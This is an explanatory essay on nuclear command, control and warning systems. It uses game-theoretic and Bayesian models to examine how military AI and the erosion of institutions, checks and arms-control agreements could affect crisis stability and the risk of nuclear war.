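# How AI and Weakening Institutions Affect the Risk of Nuclear War

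## How nuclear command, warning and crisis stability work

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine are modernising their arsenals and investing in military AI, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A nuclear war between two of them could begin because a leader wanted one, or because of a false warning, a commander acting without permission, or a conventional attack mistaken for the start of a nuclear one. Governments guard against these risks with machines, trained staff, and rules about who decides what. AI is changing the machines, while in some of these states the staff, the rules and the agreements with rivals are by several measures getting weaker.

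Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits orders. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, cites an estimate that American NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

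### From a missile launch to a launch order

Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, worked out how long each step would take if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, gives this sequence:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A US infrared satellite detects the rocket plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
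| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon transmits the order |
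| 20–22 | Crews check the codes and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

The satellite data go to several places at once, including NORAD (the joint US–Canadian aerospace warning command), Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, and the Pentagon's command centre. Teams there have about three minutes to report how confident they are that the warning is real. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted 2011 instruction that governs this work. The instruction divides the work into detection (distinguishing a launch from background such as aurora and solar glare), discrimination (determining whether the missile threatens US interests) and notification. Operators can adjust how readily the system reports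 an event, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles in a war zone, US commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires warning that is both fast and unambiguous. Newer procedures may have replaced parts of the instruction, but any detector involves a trade-off between speed and false reports.

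The main protection against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, the principle that two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, should both show the attack. For example, glare that resembles a rocket plume to an infrared sensor returns no radar echo. But radar detects missiles later than satellites do. In Blair's sequence, the president has already heard the options by the time the radars detect anything, and Knight-Boyle (2025) points out in *All the King's Weapons* that a president under enough time pressure could order a launch before data from the second source arrives.

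Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the conference call normally begins with advisers trying to confirm what is happening. More senior people then join, and the president comes on only if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, duty officers would probably bring the president in immediately. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) describes the same escalation as a series of formal conferences, the first to assess the warning, later ones to coordinate a response, and the last to oversee transmission of the order. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs should be on the line, but staff may fail to reach them in time. The president decides alone either way, and US law requires no consultation.

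To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card, which proves identity but does not itself launch anything. The Pentagon centre turns the chosen option into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and sends it to the forces by satellite and radio. Submarines can receive it while submerged through very low frequency signals, some of them sent by aircraft that trail long antennas. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-person crews. Any two crews can launch the missiles with their keys, even if the other three refuse, and nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

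### How much time a leader has

The decision window is the time between a credible warning and the last moment at which a leader can act on it. In Blair's sequence it lasts about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes, while NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, puts it at two to three at best. These are all estimates that start from a flight time of about half an hour and subtract assumed times for assessment and launch. According to the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, US launch procedures take about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for detection, assessment and decision together.

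Missiles from submarines close to the coast could arrive in half the time. Blair (2007) puts flight times at 12 to 30 minutes overall. In the sequence in the table, a 15-minute flight would leave the president no time to decide, because the briefing ends at minute 10 and the first launch comes about five minutes after the president's order. Officers would presumably skip or overlap steps. Flights between neighbours such as India and Pakistan are even shorter.

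All this haste serves one option, launch on warning, which means firing after detecting an attack but before it lands. A president can also wait, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea might well survive. The submarines are the core of the US second-strike force, the weapons that a state expects to survive an attack and retaliate. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), 981 of the 1,420 deployed US warheads counted under the New START treaty with Russia were on submarine missiles in September 2022, and 396 were on land-based ones. Launching on warning therefore guards against losing the land-based missiles, which carry the smaller share of the warheads, and against an attack crippling the command system before any order goes out.

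Critics would give up the option to launch promptly, because a president who cannot launch in haste has to wait for better information. Defenders of the option answer that the president is free to delay, that having both choices strengthens deterrence, and that a president and advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack in present conditions. That last claim may be right, but it depends on someone on the call being able and willing to say that the data are ambiguous.

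Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios.

Other states have built different chains of command, and outsiders know less about them. Russian procedure requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together (Arceneaux 2023, *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*). Saunders (2021) told a US congressional commission that Chinese orders probably run from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, through its operations centre and the Rocket Force headquarters to the missile bases. China has been building satellites and radars that would let it fire before incoming warheads explode. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security regards this kind of prompt launch as a major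 departure from China's decades-long policy of keeping its warheads in storage.

### Why "always" and "never" conflict

A nuclear command system must ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. In American doctrine, the first requirement is positive control and the second is negative control.

A government needs to be able to retaliate and to prevent unwanted use of its nuclear weapons, but most measures that help with one hurt the other. If it fears that an enemy strike will kill its leaders before they can respond, it can give field commanders the ability to fire on their own. This makes retaliation more certain, but fewer people have to agree before a weapon is launched. The government can instead add locks, codes and layers of approval, and store warheads away from missiles. These steps make unwanted use less likely, but they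 also slow the response and give a first strike against the arsenal a better chance of succeeding.

Every state must eventually give soldiers and sailors the ability to fire its nuclear weapons, so Arceneaux sorts states by whether they do this in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late. Early delegation in a crisis worries him a good deal, because commanders gain the ability to fire just as information gets worse, and because the preparations may look to the other side like preparations for attack. He places North Korea and Russia in this group and China among the late delegators. Russia's placement is doubtful because it rests partly on the claim that Russia keeps warheads off its ballistic missiles in peacetime, which is hard to reconcile with Blair's account of Russian and American missiles ready to launch within minutes.

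### Crisis stability and the ways a war could start

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by using nuclear weapons first. Arms-race stability applies to the years before a crisis and means that neither side sees a strong reason to build more or different weapons out of fear of what the other is building. Either can exist without the other. A treaty that froze both arsenals would limit the arms race, but if those arsenals consisted of many-warhead missiles in vulnerable silos, each side could destroy several enemy warheads for each one it used, and a crisis would be very dangerous. New submarines might provoke a rival into building more of its own and still reduce the pressure on both countries to act quickly in a crisis. AI that could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers would probably damage both kinds of stability. Shanahan argues that it would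 increase the incentive to strike early, and the country whose forces were exposed would have a strong reason to build more.

(Many authors write "strategic stability" instead. SIPRI uses it for the absence of any incentive to strike first. Arceneaux means something broader, the ability of states to get through a crisis without nuclear use at all.)

Nuclear use is deliberate when a leader intends it, for instance to end a conventional war the country is losing. It is accidental when a weapon launches through mishandling or bad design, and unauthorised when the people who hold the weapon fire it without permission. Escalation is inadvertent when a deliberate act affects the other side in a way nobody foresaw. SIPRI gives the example of a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker is targeting the conventional forces, but the victim responds as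 if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

A launch in response to a false alarm fits none of these well. The leader means to fire and has the authority, but there is no attack. Such a launch is a miscalculation, a decision based on a wrong belief about the other side's intentions, capabilities or likely response. It deserves its own category because the usual safeguards do not prevent it. Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a US weapon launching without a presidential order as extremely low because of locks, codes and two-person rules. These safeguards establish that an order is genuine, so they do not stop a genuine order from a misinformed president. The only protection against such an order is people who doubt the warning, as a Soviet officer did in 1983.

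### Three uses of AI

AI can enter this chain at different points, and the dangers differ accordingly.

Pattern recognition in sensors is the oldest use. American warning satellites were already separating missile plumes from background clutter automatically in the 1970s, and Hays expects newer methods to help tell real launches from space debris or solar reflections. Better sorting would give leaders more time and fewer false alarms. The risk comes when software merges the sources. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, found Chinese military researchers working on models that combine readings from many sensors into a single assessment. An officer who receives only that assessment may be unable to tell whether radar and satellite agreed or whether one of them gave a high-confidence reading that was wrong. The two sources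 then no longer serve as a check on each other, and a fault in the model becomes a common-mode failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Richter and Tom infer China's direction from journals and textbooks, and they caution that no outsider can be confident about its actual procedures.

A decision-support system sorts information or proposes options while a person decides. Large language models, AI systems trained on text that answer questions, reason and can act through software, mostly fall into this category. The typical problem with decision-support systems is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Software far removed from the nuclear system can still affect nuclear decisions. Shanahan worries that an intelligence assessment drafted with a language model could feed into nuclear planning without a label, leaving decision-makers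 unaware that AI had shaped it. He wants US leaders to require disclosure.

Autonomous action means that a machine acts without a person's approval. A computer that launches nuclear weapons is the extreme case, and US policy rules it out. A less extreme and more immediate example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly navigate on its own once deployed. SIPRI is also concerned about autonomous conventional weapons with counterforce potential, meaning that they could attack an enemy's nuclear weapons or the system that commands them. The same language model can be used for decision support or as an autonomous agent, depending on whether a person has to approve what it does.

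### What institutional decline means

"Institutional decline" can mean weaker checks on leaders, the loss of skilled or candid staff, or the decay of agreements and communication channels between states. A country can suffer one of these without the others.

Checks on a leader's nuclear orders are weaker than many people assume, even in the United States. Kehler said that an officer who received an unexpected nuclear order should reply "we need more information" rather than "no". Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. Officials have twice improvised checks of their own. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from President Nixon. In the last months of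 Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him about any such order. Knight-Boyle notes that subordinates had no obligation to comply with either request. Such a check ends when the official who provides it leaves, and a president can appoint someone else.

Staff matter because much of the chain consists of people making judgements under time pressure. A warning team that has lost its experienced analysts, or whose members have learned that expressing doubt ends careers, will still report a confidence level at minute four, but that assessment will be less reliable.

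Between states, the clearest recent loss is New START, whose limits on US strategic forces ended on February 5, 2026. Informal channels matter too. Milley also called his Chinese counterpart in those months to say that the United States was not planning an attack. He could do so only because the two men could reach each other and had some reason to believe what they heard.

Institutional decline is a change over time, whereas autocracy is a type of government, and a stable autocracy can keep very strict nuclear procedures. Its leader may even have a special motive to do so, since Arceneaux finds that tight central control typically grows out of leaders' distrust of their own officers. Russia's formal procedure involves three officials, while the American one requires only the president. But strict custody does not protect against the leader's own mistakes. In a personalist regime, where one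 leader controls appointments and policy with few effective checks, the other two Russian officials may add little protection. Procedures can also loosen for reasons unrelated to decline. Richter and Tom report that a Chinese missile-force research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command down.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No one has observed a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so researchers cannot measure how often one occurs or compare the rate before and after AI. They rely on indirect evidence. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions. The record of false alarms and crises covers real events, but it is short, partly secret, and limited to cases that ended without nuclear war. Experiments put people or language models into invented crises, where researchers can vary one factor at a time but no one is in real danger. Records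 of military AI in use come mostly from conventional war. Institutional data track things like dismissals, courts and treaties, which may not affect what happens in a command centre. Forecasters estimate the risk numerically, usually by weighing the other sources. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial but not sufficient, because no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

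## Models of when striking first looks safer than waiting

A leader who does not want a nuclear war may still order an attack if he or she believes that the enemy is about to attack and that striking first would reduce the damage to his or her own country. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this fear could lead two rational players to attack each other.

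### The threshold

In the simplest model, a leader can strike or wait. The leader's country loses F if it strikes first and R if the enemy does, and p is the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy will strike. F is greater than zero because the enemy will fire back with whatever survives. Suppose that if both sides wait, neither loses anything. A leader who waits then expects to lose p × R, while one who strikes loses F whatever the enemy was planning. Striking therefore looks better when p is greater than F/R.

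If F is 60 and R is 100, striking first looks better only if the leader puts the chance of an enemy attack above 0.6. If better targeting then allows the country to destroy more of the enemy's weapons on the ground, and F falls to 30, that threshold drops to 0.3 even though the enemy has become no more hostile.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". Daniel Ellsberg was then an economist at RAND, an American research institute that advised the military, and his version also lets peace have a cost, which turns out to matter for AI. If retaliation would be about as destructive as a first strike, F is close to R and the threshold is close to 1. A government in that position would rather wait even if it were nearly certain that an attack was coming. He worried about low thresholds, where a government could rationally attack on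 the sort of ambiguous evidence that every warning system produces from time to time. (How warnings change p is the subject of the next section.)

### How one side's threshold affects the other

Better targeting on one side changes the other side's calculation too. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to strengthen deterrence by putting slow-reacting, unprotected American missiles in Europe. Because the Soviets could destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, they would add little to American retaliation, but they would add a lot to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would have more to lose from being struck first (a higher R, and so a lower threshold) and more reason to expect it (a higher p). Ellsberg preferred missile submarines, which make retaliation more certain without improving a first strike much.

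The basic model in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) does not produce a spiral in which each side's fear feeds the other's until somebody attacks. Schelling gave peace a value of 1, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5 and being the victim of one −0.5. He also gave each side a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking by mistake or irrationally. When that chance is 0.2 for each, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. When it is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. War becomes certain once the chance exceeds 0.5, but below that level mutual fear adds nothing to the original risk of a mistaken or irrational attack.

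This all-or-nothing result depends on both sides knowing the numbers. Schelling restored the gradual spiral by assuming that frightened people become more likely to shoot, that a divided government decides by vote, or that a government that grows more afraid sets its warning system to react to weaker evidence.

Uncertainty about the other side's fear can have a similar effect. Suppose neither government knows how alarmed the other is, and each thinks the other's estimate of p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. If both thresholds are 0.6, neither government can be alarmed enough to strike, and both know it. If one threshold falls to 0.3, two-fifths of the possible estimates lie above it, so the other government sees a 0.4 chance of being attacked. That is below its own threshold of 0.6, so it waits. If both thresholds fall to 0.3, each government sees a 0.4 chance of attack and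 has a reason to strike first. The numbers are invented, but the result fits Ellsberg's suggestion that the interaction matters most when both thresholds are low.

In the 1980s, RAND researchers applied the same comparison to actual arsenals. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked being struck first. This work led to Kent and Thaler's first-strike stability index, which essentially measures how close those two outcomes are for each side. The 1988 study found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. It also found that merely cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and could reduce it, because the types of weapons and their basing mattered more.

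### What the model leaves out

Besides striking or waiting, real leaders can concede something, send bombers into the air, put submarines to sea or telephone the other side. Powell's *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) analyses a class of crisis games that are completely stable even though striking first carries an advantage. So a low F/R does not imply that anyone will attack.

A government's decision is also shaped by several people, so its threshold for striking first is not fixed. Schelling wrote that a quick decision in a crisis may depend on who is present, which studies the staff have finished and how forceful particular advisers are. If an adviser who would have questioned the estimate of p has left, the leader may act on a higher estimate.

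The model has only two countries, so it can't represent two countries acting together against a third. *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters 2026) argues that if the United States, Russia and China have comparable arsenals, any two of them together could gain first-strike superiority over the third. Peters writes for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and wants the United States to abandon mutual vulnerability.

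The models also leave out politics. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or inadvertent escalation, driven mainly by military considerations, have been the primary causes of modern wars. Schelling's generation had Pearl Harbor and the mobilisations of July 1914 in mind. But most historians now treat the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices, and before Pearl Harbor the United States had made demands on Japan that both governments understood would very likely lead to war.

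I don't expect earlier wars to settle the question, because no country in 1914 could destroy most of an enemy's military power in half an hour. But Gavin is right that p can't be derived from the weapons alone, since American leaders do not fear a disarming strike from nuclear-armed France.

Governments may even want some instability. In July 1961 Schelling advised President Kennedy that if the United States used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should use them to signal resolve and raise the risk, and treat the destruction of targets as incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, later objected in an interview that the United States might use three weapons, the Soviets six and the United States then twelve, until somebody decided to seek the advantage of a first strike. In the model, every signal of resolve also raises the other side's p.

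### How AI could lower the cost of striking first

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that an attacker can undermine a rival's ability to retaliate in broadly three ways. It can destroy the rival's weapons, disable the command network so that no launch order gets through, or intercept the missiles the rival launches. AI could help with all three, and the gains from each would multiply.

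Suppose the enemy has 1,000 warheads. If 10 per cent survive the attack, 90 per cent of those receive an order to launch, and defences stop 30 per cent of the warheads launched, 63 land. If instead 2 per cent survive, half of those receive the order, and defences stop 80 per cent, only two land. But F does not fall in proportion to the number that land, because the first few to hit large cities do so much of the damage. A president would probably regard 30 warheads as about as unacceptable as 63. AI would have to bring the number that land close to zero for F to fall as it does in the example with 60 and 30.

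*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, argues that AI could do this, as does his longer blog post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* His scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when either the United States or China has a large lead in AI. The technologies he relies on (satellite surveillance, space-based interceptors and better missile guidance) already exist in some form but are too expensive or slow to deploy at the necessary scale. In his scenario, AI makes these technologies cheap by automating most of their research, design and production. He estimates that the leading country could be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead.

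The analysis is qualitative and its author is a blogger without access to classified data, so the estimate of two to five years deserves little weight. He expects AI to automate most programming by the 2030s, and part of this has happened early, since it already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Building and launching the hardware will take longer.

Submarines are the hardest targets for an attacker, who has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI would most plausibly help by combining weak signals from many sources, such as sonar, magnetic sensors that detect a steel hull, and satellite radar that might detect the wake on the surface. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors.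 Winter-Levy doubts this would be enough, because covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and a rival could sabotage sensors in contested waters.

The attacker also has to find every submarine at about the same time. If it has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, the probability of finding all ten is only 35 per cent. At 99 per cent each, the probability is still only 90 per cent, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure. The chances may not be independent, because a new sensor that worked against one submarine might well work against all of them. Something similar happened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier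 than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy cites a recent study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. That forecast would be less reassuring if AI sped up research so much that one side had no time to respond.

**Mobile missiles** on trucks are easier to find than submarines. Pimpale writes that Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, where a surprise attack would catch them at known locations. Once the trucks disperse, the attacker has to find them and track them as they move. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of its last known position after a half-hour missile flight, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. With a ten-minute flight from a nearby submarine,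 the area is about 220 square kilometres. Roads and terrain limit where the trucks can go, which makes these areas smaller, and continuous tracking combined with missiles that can change their aim in flight would shrink them further. Crews can hide the trucks with netting or under bridges and in tunnels. Pimpale thinks satellites and AI image analysis could still locate most dispersed launchers, but he concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

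*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, shows how governments and their advisers view these risks. Chinese and American analysts each seem to doubt the way of hiding nuclear weapons that they know best. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors threatened US submarines, and suggested that the United States acquire mobile missiles.

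Non-military data could also help an attacker. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 32 experts for NTI, notes that one contact between a smartphone and a phone mast can involve as many as 200 data fields, some of which end up with data brokers. AI could use this data to learn the routines of the people who operate nuclear forces. An attack on those forces may not require nuclear weapons. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched drones from civilian trucks at five Russian air bases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. Parked bombers are the easiest nuclear targets, so the raid is weak evidence about whether submarines are vulnerable.

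Command networks are a tempting target because disabling them could stop weapons that the attacker cannot find. AI might help someone break into the systems a navy uses to communicate with its submarines. But an attacker would have trouble knowing beforehand whether it had cut every route, and the attempt would look like the start of a disarming strike. In May 2025 Indian BrahMos cruise missiles hit Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, near the country's nuclear command centres. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) cites this as a case of AI-enabled weapons attacking nuclear infrastructure. Su and colleagues say only that the base was close to the command centres, and their source for the missiles' AI guidance is a Pakistani institute. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear.

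**Missile defence** would have to stop the remaining warheads. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired two at each warhead, it could engage 22 warheads and, assuming the misses were independent, stop about 18. That might be enough against North Korea, but one Russian submarine could overwhelm it. Pimpale proposes thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. For comparison, SpaceX, which has by far the largest satellite fleet, had just over 8,000 satellites when Shaw and colleagues wrote.

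A defence too weak to stop a full attack can still worry a rival, because after a first strike it would face only the rival's surviving weapons. For this reason, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide defences generally erode stability. They thought there might be a safe level of defence, strong enough to stop accidental launches and small attackers but too weak to threaten a superpower's ability to retaliate. The first phase of the American programme then under discussion seemed to exceed that level.

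Another problem with applying the F/R rule to a disarming strike is that F and p rise together. F is lowest in peacetime, when trucks are in their garrisons, some submarines are in port and nobody expects an attack. But p is also close to zero then, so fear of surprise attack gives no reason to strike. In a crisis p rises, but the enemy also disperses its forces, which raises F. Pimpale's scenario is a peacetime strike, so the attacker would need a motive other than fear of an imminent attack.

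### Hiding, decoys and misplaced confidence

Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology had been eroding deterrence for years before the current wave of AI. States protect their weapons mainly by hardening or hiding them. They argued that accurate missiles have undermined hardening and that better sensors have undermined hiding. Geist argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), however, that AI is at least as useful to the side hiding its weapons as to the side looking for them. It can help design decoys, generate false signals and exploit the errors of the enemy's own AI, which makes war more confusing for everyone.

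The defender can use inexpensive tricks, such as playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and can jam or manipulate sensors. The defender also has the easier task, since a few surviving weapons are enough for retaliation, while the attacker needs to find nearly every weapon. I think Geist's side has the stronger argument about submarines for the next decade or so. Lieber and Press seem to have the stronger argument about silos and, increasingly, mobile launchers, especially those of a small country that a rival can watch continuously.

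Deception may make an attacker hold back because it cannot trust its sensors, but it can also make a defender see an attack that is not there. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes recent Chinese wargames in which opposing AIs try to distort each other's picture of events. If such methods are used against warning systems, the technology that keeps F high could also raise p.

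A leader's decision depends on what the leader believes F to be. Lalwani asked her interviewer to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Most presidents would presumably have doubts, and no one could test the claim fully without attacking. But leaders sometimes believe exaggerated claims about new weapons. Americans in the 1950s believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and neither existed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the related argument that the risks countries will take in bringing AI into the nuclear domain depend on beliefs about technological progress as well as on the progress itself.

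Su and colleagues warn that a weaker state that doubts its forces would survive could be tempted to strike first. The F/R rule supports this only in part. If the weaker state expects the stronger side to destroy it either way, F and R are nearly equal and it gains almost nothing by going first. It has more reason to spread its weapons out, build more of them or prepare to launch on warning than to strike first. Pakistan is developing missiles with several warheads each, partly in answer to India's missile defences. The United States and Russia can do the same more freely now that no treaty limits their arsenals. Such measures raise the attacker's F, although launch on warning does so by making a false alarm more dangerous.

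### Attacking to prevent a rival's AI lead

So far the model has assumed that waiting brings no loss unless the rival attacks. If a government expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently at the rival's mercy, waiting brings a loss, W, even without an attack. The expected loss from waiting becomes (1 − p) × W + p × R, and striking looks better when p exceeds (F − W)/(R − W), if W is less than R. The table shows this threshold for R = 100.

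| Cost of waiting (W) | Threshold if F is 60 | Threshold if F is 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 0.33 | None: striking looks better even if p is zero |

An attack of the last kind is preventive, meaning that it aims to stop a future danger, whereas a pre-emptive attack tries to beat one that seems imminent. Gavin's account of 1941 fits this version of the model better than the original, because Japan had little reason to fear an American surprise attack, but American demands had made waiting look very damaging.

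*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* explains why W could be high. China has deterred the United States with about 16 per cent as many warheads, but policymakers tend to see AI as a race in which second place means total defeat. Some also fear that a rival who pulled ahead would stay ahead forever. When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a better model than Americans had expected, commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment".

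In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this fear can produce a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the effort, first through espionage and covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, through physical attacks on data centres. Since every major power can do this to the others, none should expect such a bid to succeed. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

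The main objections are about timing and information. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, replied that governments cannot reliably tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. They can count chips and buildings, but an algorithmic breakthrough may leave no visible trace, so a state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, accepted the general idea but thought the proposed trigger, a project in which AI rapidly improves AI, comes too late and is too hard to recognise. He wanted clearer limits set earlier.

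Mutual assured AI malfunction requires a state to attack first, based on a guess about someone else's research, whereas a nuclear power has to carry out its threat only after someone attacks it. I find this difference from nuclear deterrence more troubling than either objection. If the target is a nuclear power whose armed forces depend on the same data centres, its leaders may interpret the sabotage as the start of a larger attack.

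Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that even a large AI lead will not let a rival completely dominate a country that can still retaliate, because the rival would risk nuclear war by threatening anything that country considers vital. On this view, W is much lower than talk of decisive leads suggests, and submarines that nobody can find protect against preventive war as well as surprise attack. Leaders of a country that relies on missiles in silos and on trucks have less reason to be reassured.

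## Models of false alarms and shorter decision time

In the strike-or-wait model, a leader's choice depends on p, the estimated chance that the enemy will attack. A report of incoming missiles can change that estimate within minutes. How far it should change depends on how often the warning system raises false alarms and how likely an attack seemed beforehand.

### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given day in peacetime is one in 100,000. Over ten million days, there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. A leader who hears an alarm should then put the chance of a real attack at about 9 per cent. If the daily chance of an attack rose to one in 1,000 in a grave crisis,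 ten million days would bring 9,900 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the leader should put the chance at about 91 per cent.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The table shows what happens if AI cuts false alarms tenfold and still detects real attacks as reliably as before.

| False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real in peacetime | Chance that an alarm is real in a grave crisis |
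| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 day in 100,000 | 50% | 99% |

False alarms now occur about once every 270 years, but each one is more convincing. The odds that an officer is right to dismiss a peacetime alarm have fallen from ten to one under the old system to even under the new one.

The risk of war from false alarms is their frequency multiplied by the chance that a leader acts on one. A tenfold cut in frequency therefore reduces the risk only if the chance of acting rises less than tenfold. The risk halves if that chance goes from 1 to 5 per cent, but rises by half if it goes from 1 to 15 per cent. In a crisis, the chance may already be too high to rise tenfold. A leader who would act on one false alarm in five, for example, can become at most five times as likely to act. An increase large enough to outweigh the cut is mostly a worry in peacetime, when leaders would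 now almost certainly not act on a false alarm.

Cutting false alarms tenfold can raise the risk of a mistaken launch only if the leader becomes more than ten times as likely to launch on each alarm. The justified belief that an alarm is real always rises by less than tenfold (about five and a half times in the peacetime example), so a leader whose readiness to launch grew in proportion to that belief would be safer with the better system. A leader who launches when belief passes a fixed threshold, as in the F/R rule, might not be. With a threshold of 0.3, this leader would ignore every peacetime alarm under the old system and launch on every one under the new, raising the yearly risk from peacetime false alarms from zero to about 0.4 per cent.

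These results all depend on the daily chance of attack, which nobody can measure. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy". If the daily chance in peacetime is one in ten million, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack is only 1 per cent, even with the improved system.

Adding a second sensor can help more than improving the first, because the second can also give a reason for doubt. Suppose a radar detects 99 per cent of attacks and repeats a satellite's false alarm only one time in 100. If the original satellite and the radar both report an attack in peacetime, the probability that it is real is about 91 per cent. If the satellite alone reports missiles during the grave crisis, the probability of an attack is also 91 per cent, but it falls to about 9 per cent if the radar shows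 nothing when the missiles should be in view. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) makes a similar point about Pearl Harbor, where American analysts misread the Japanese fleet's radio silence, which carried a good deal of information.

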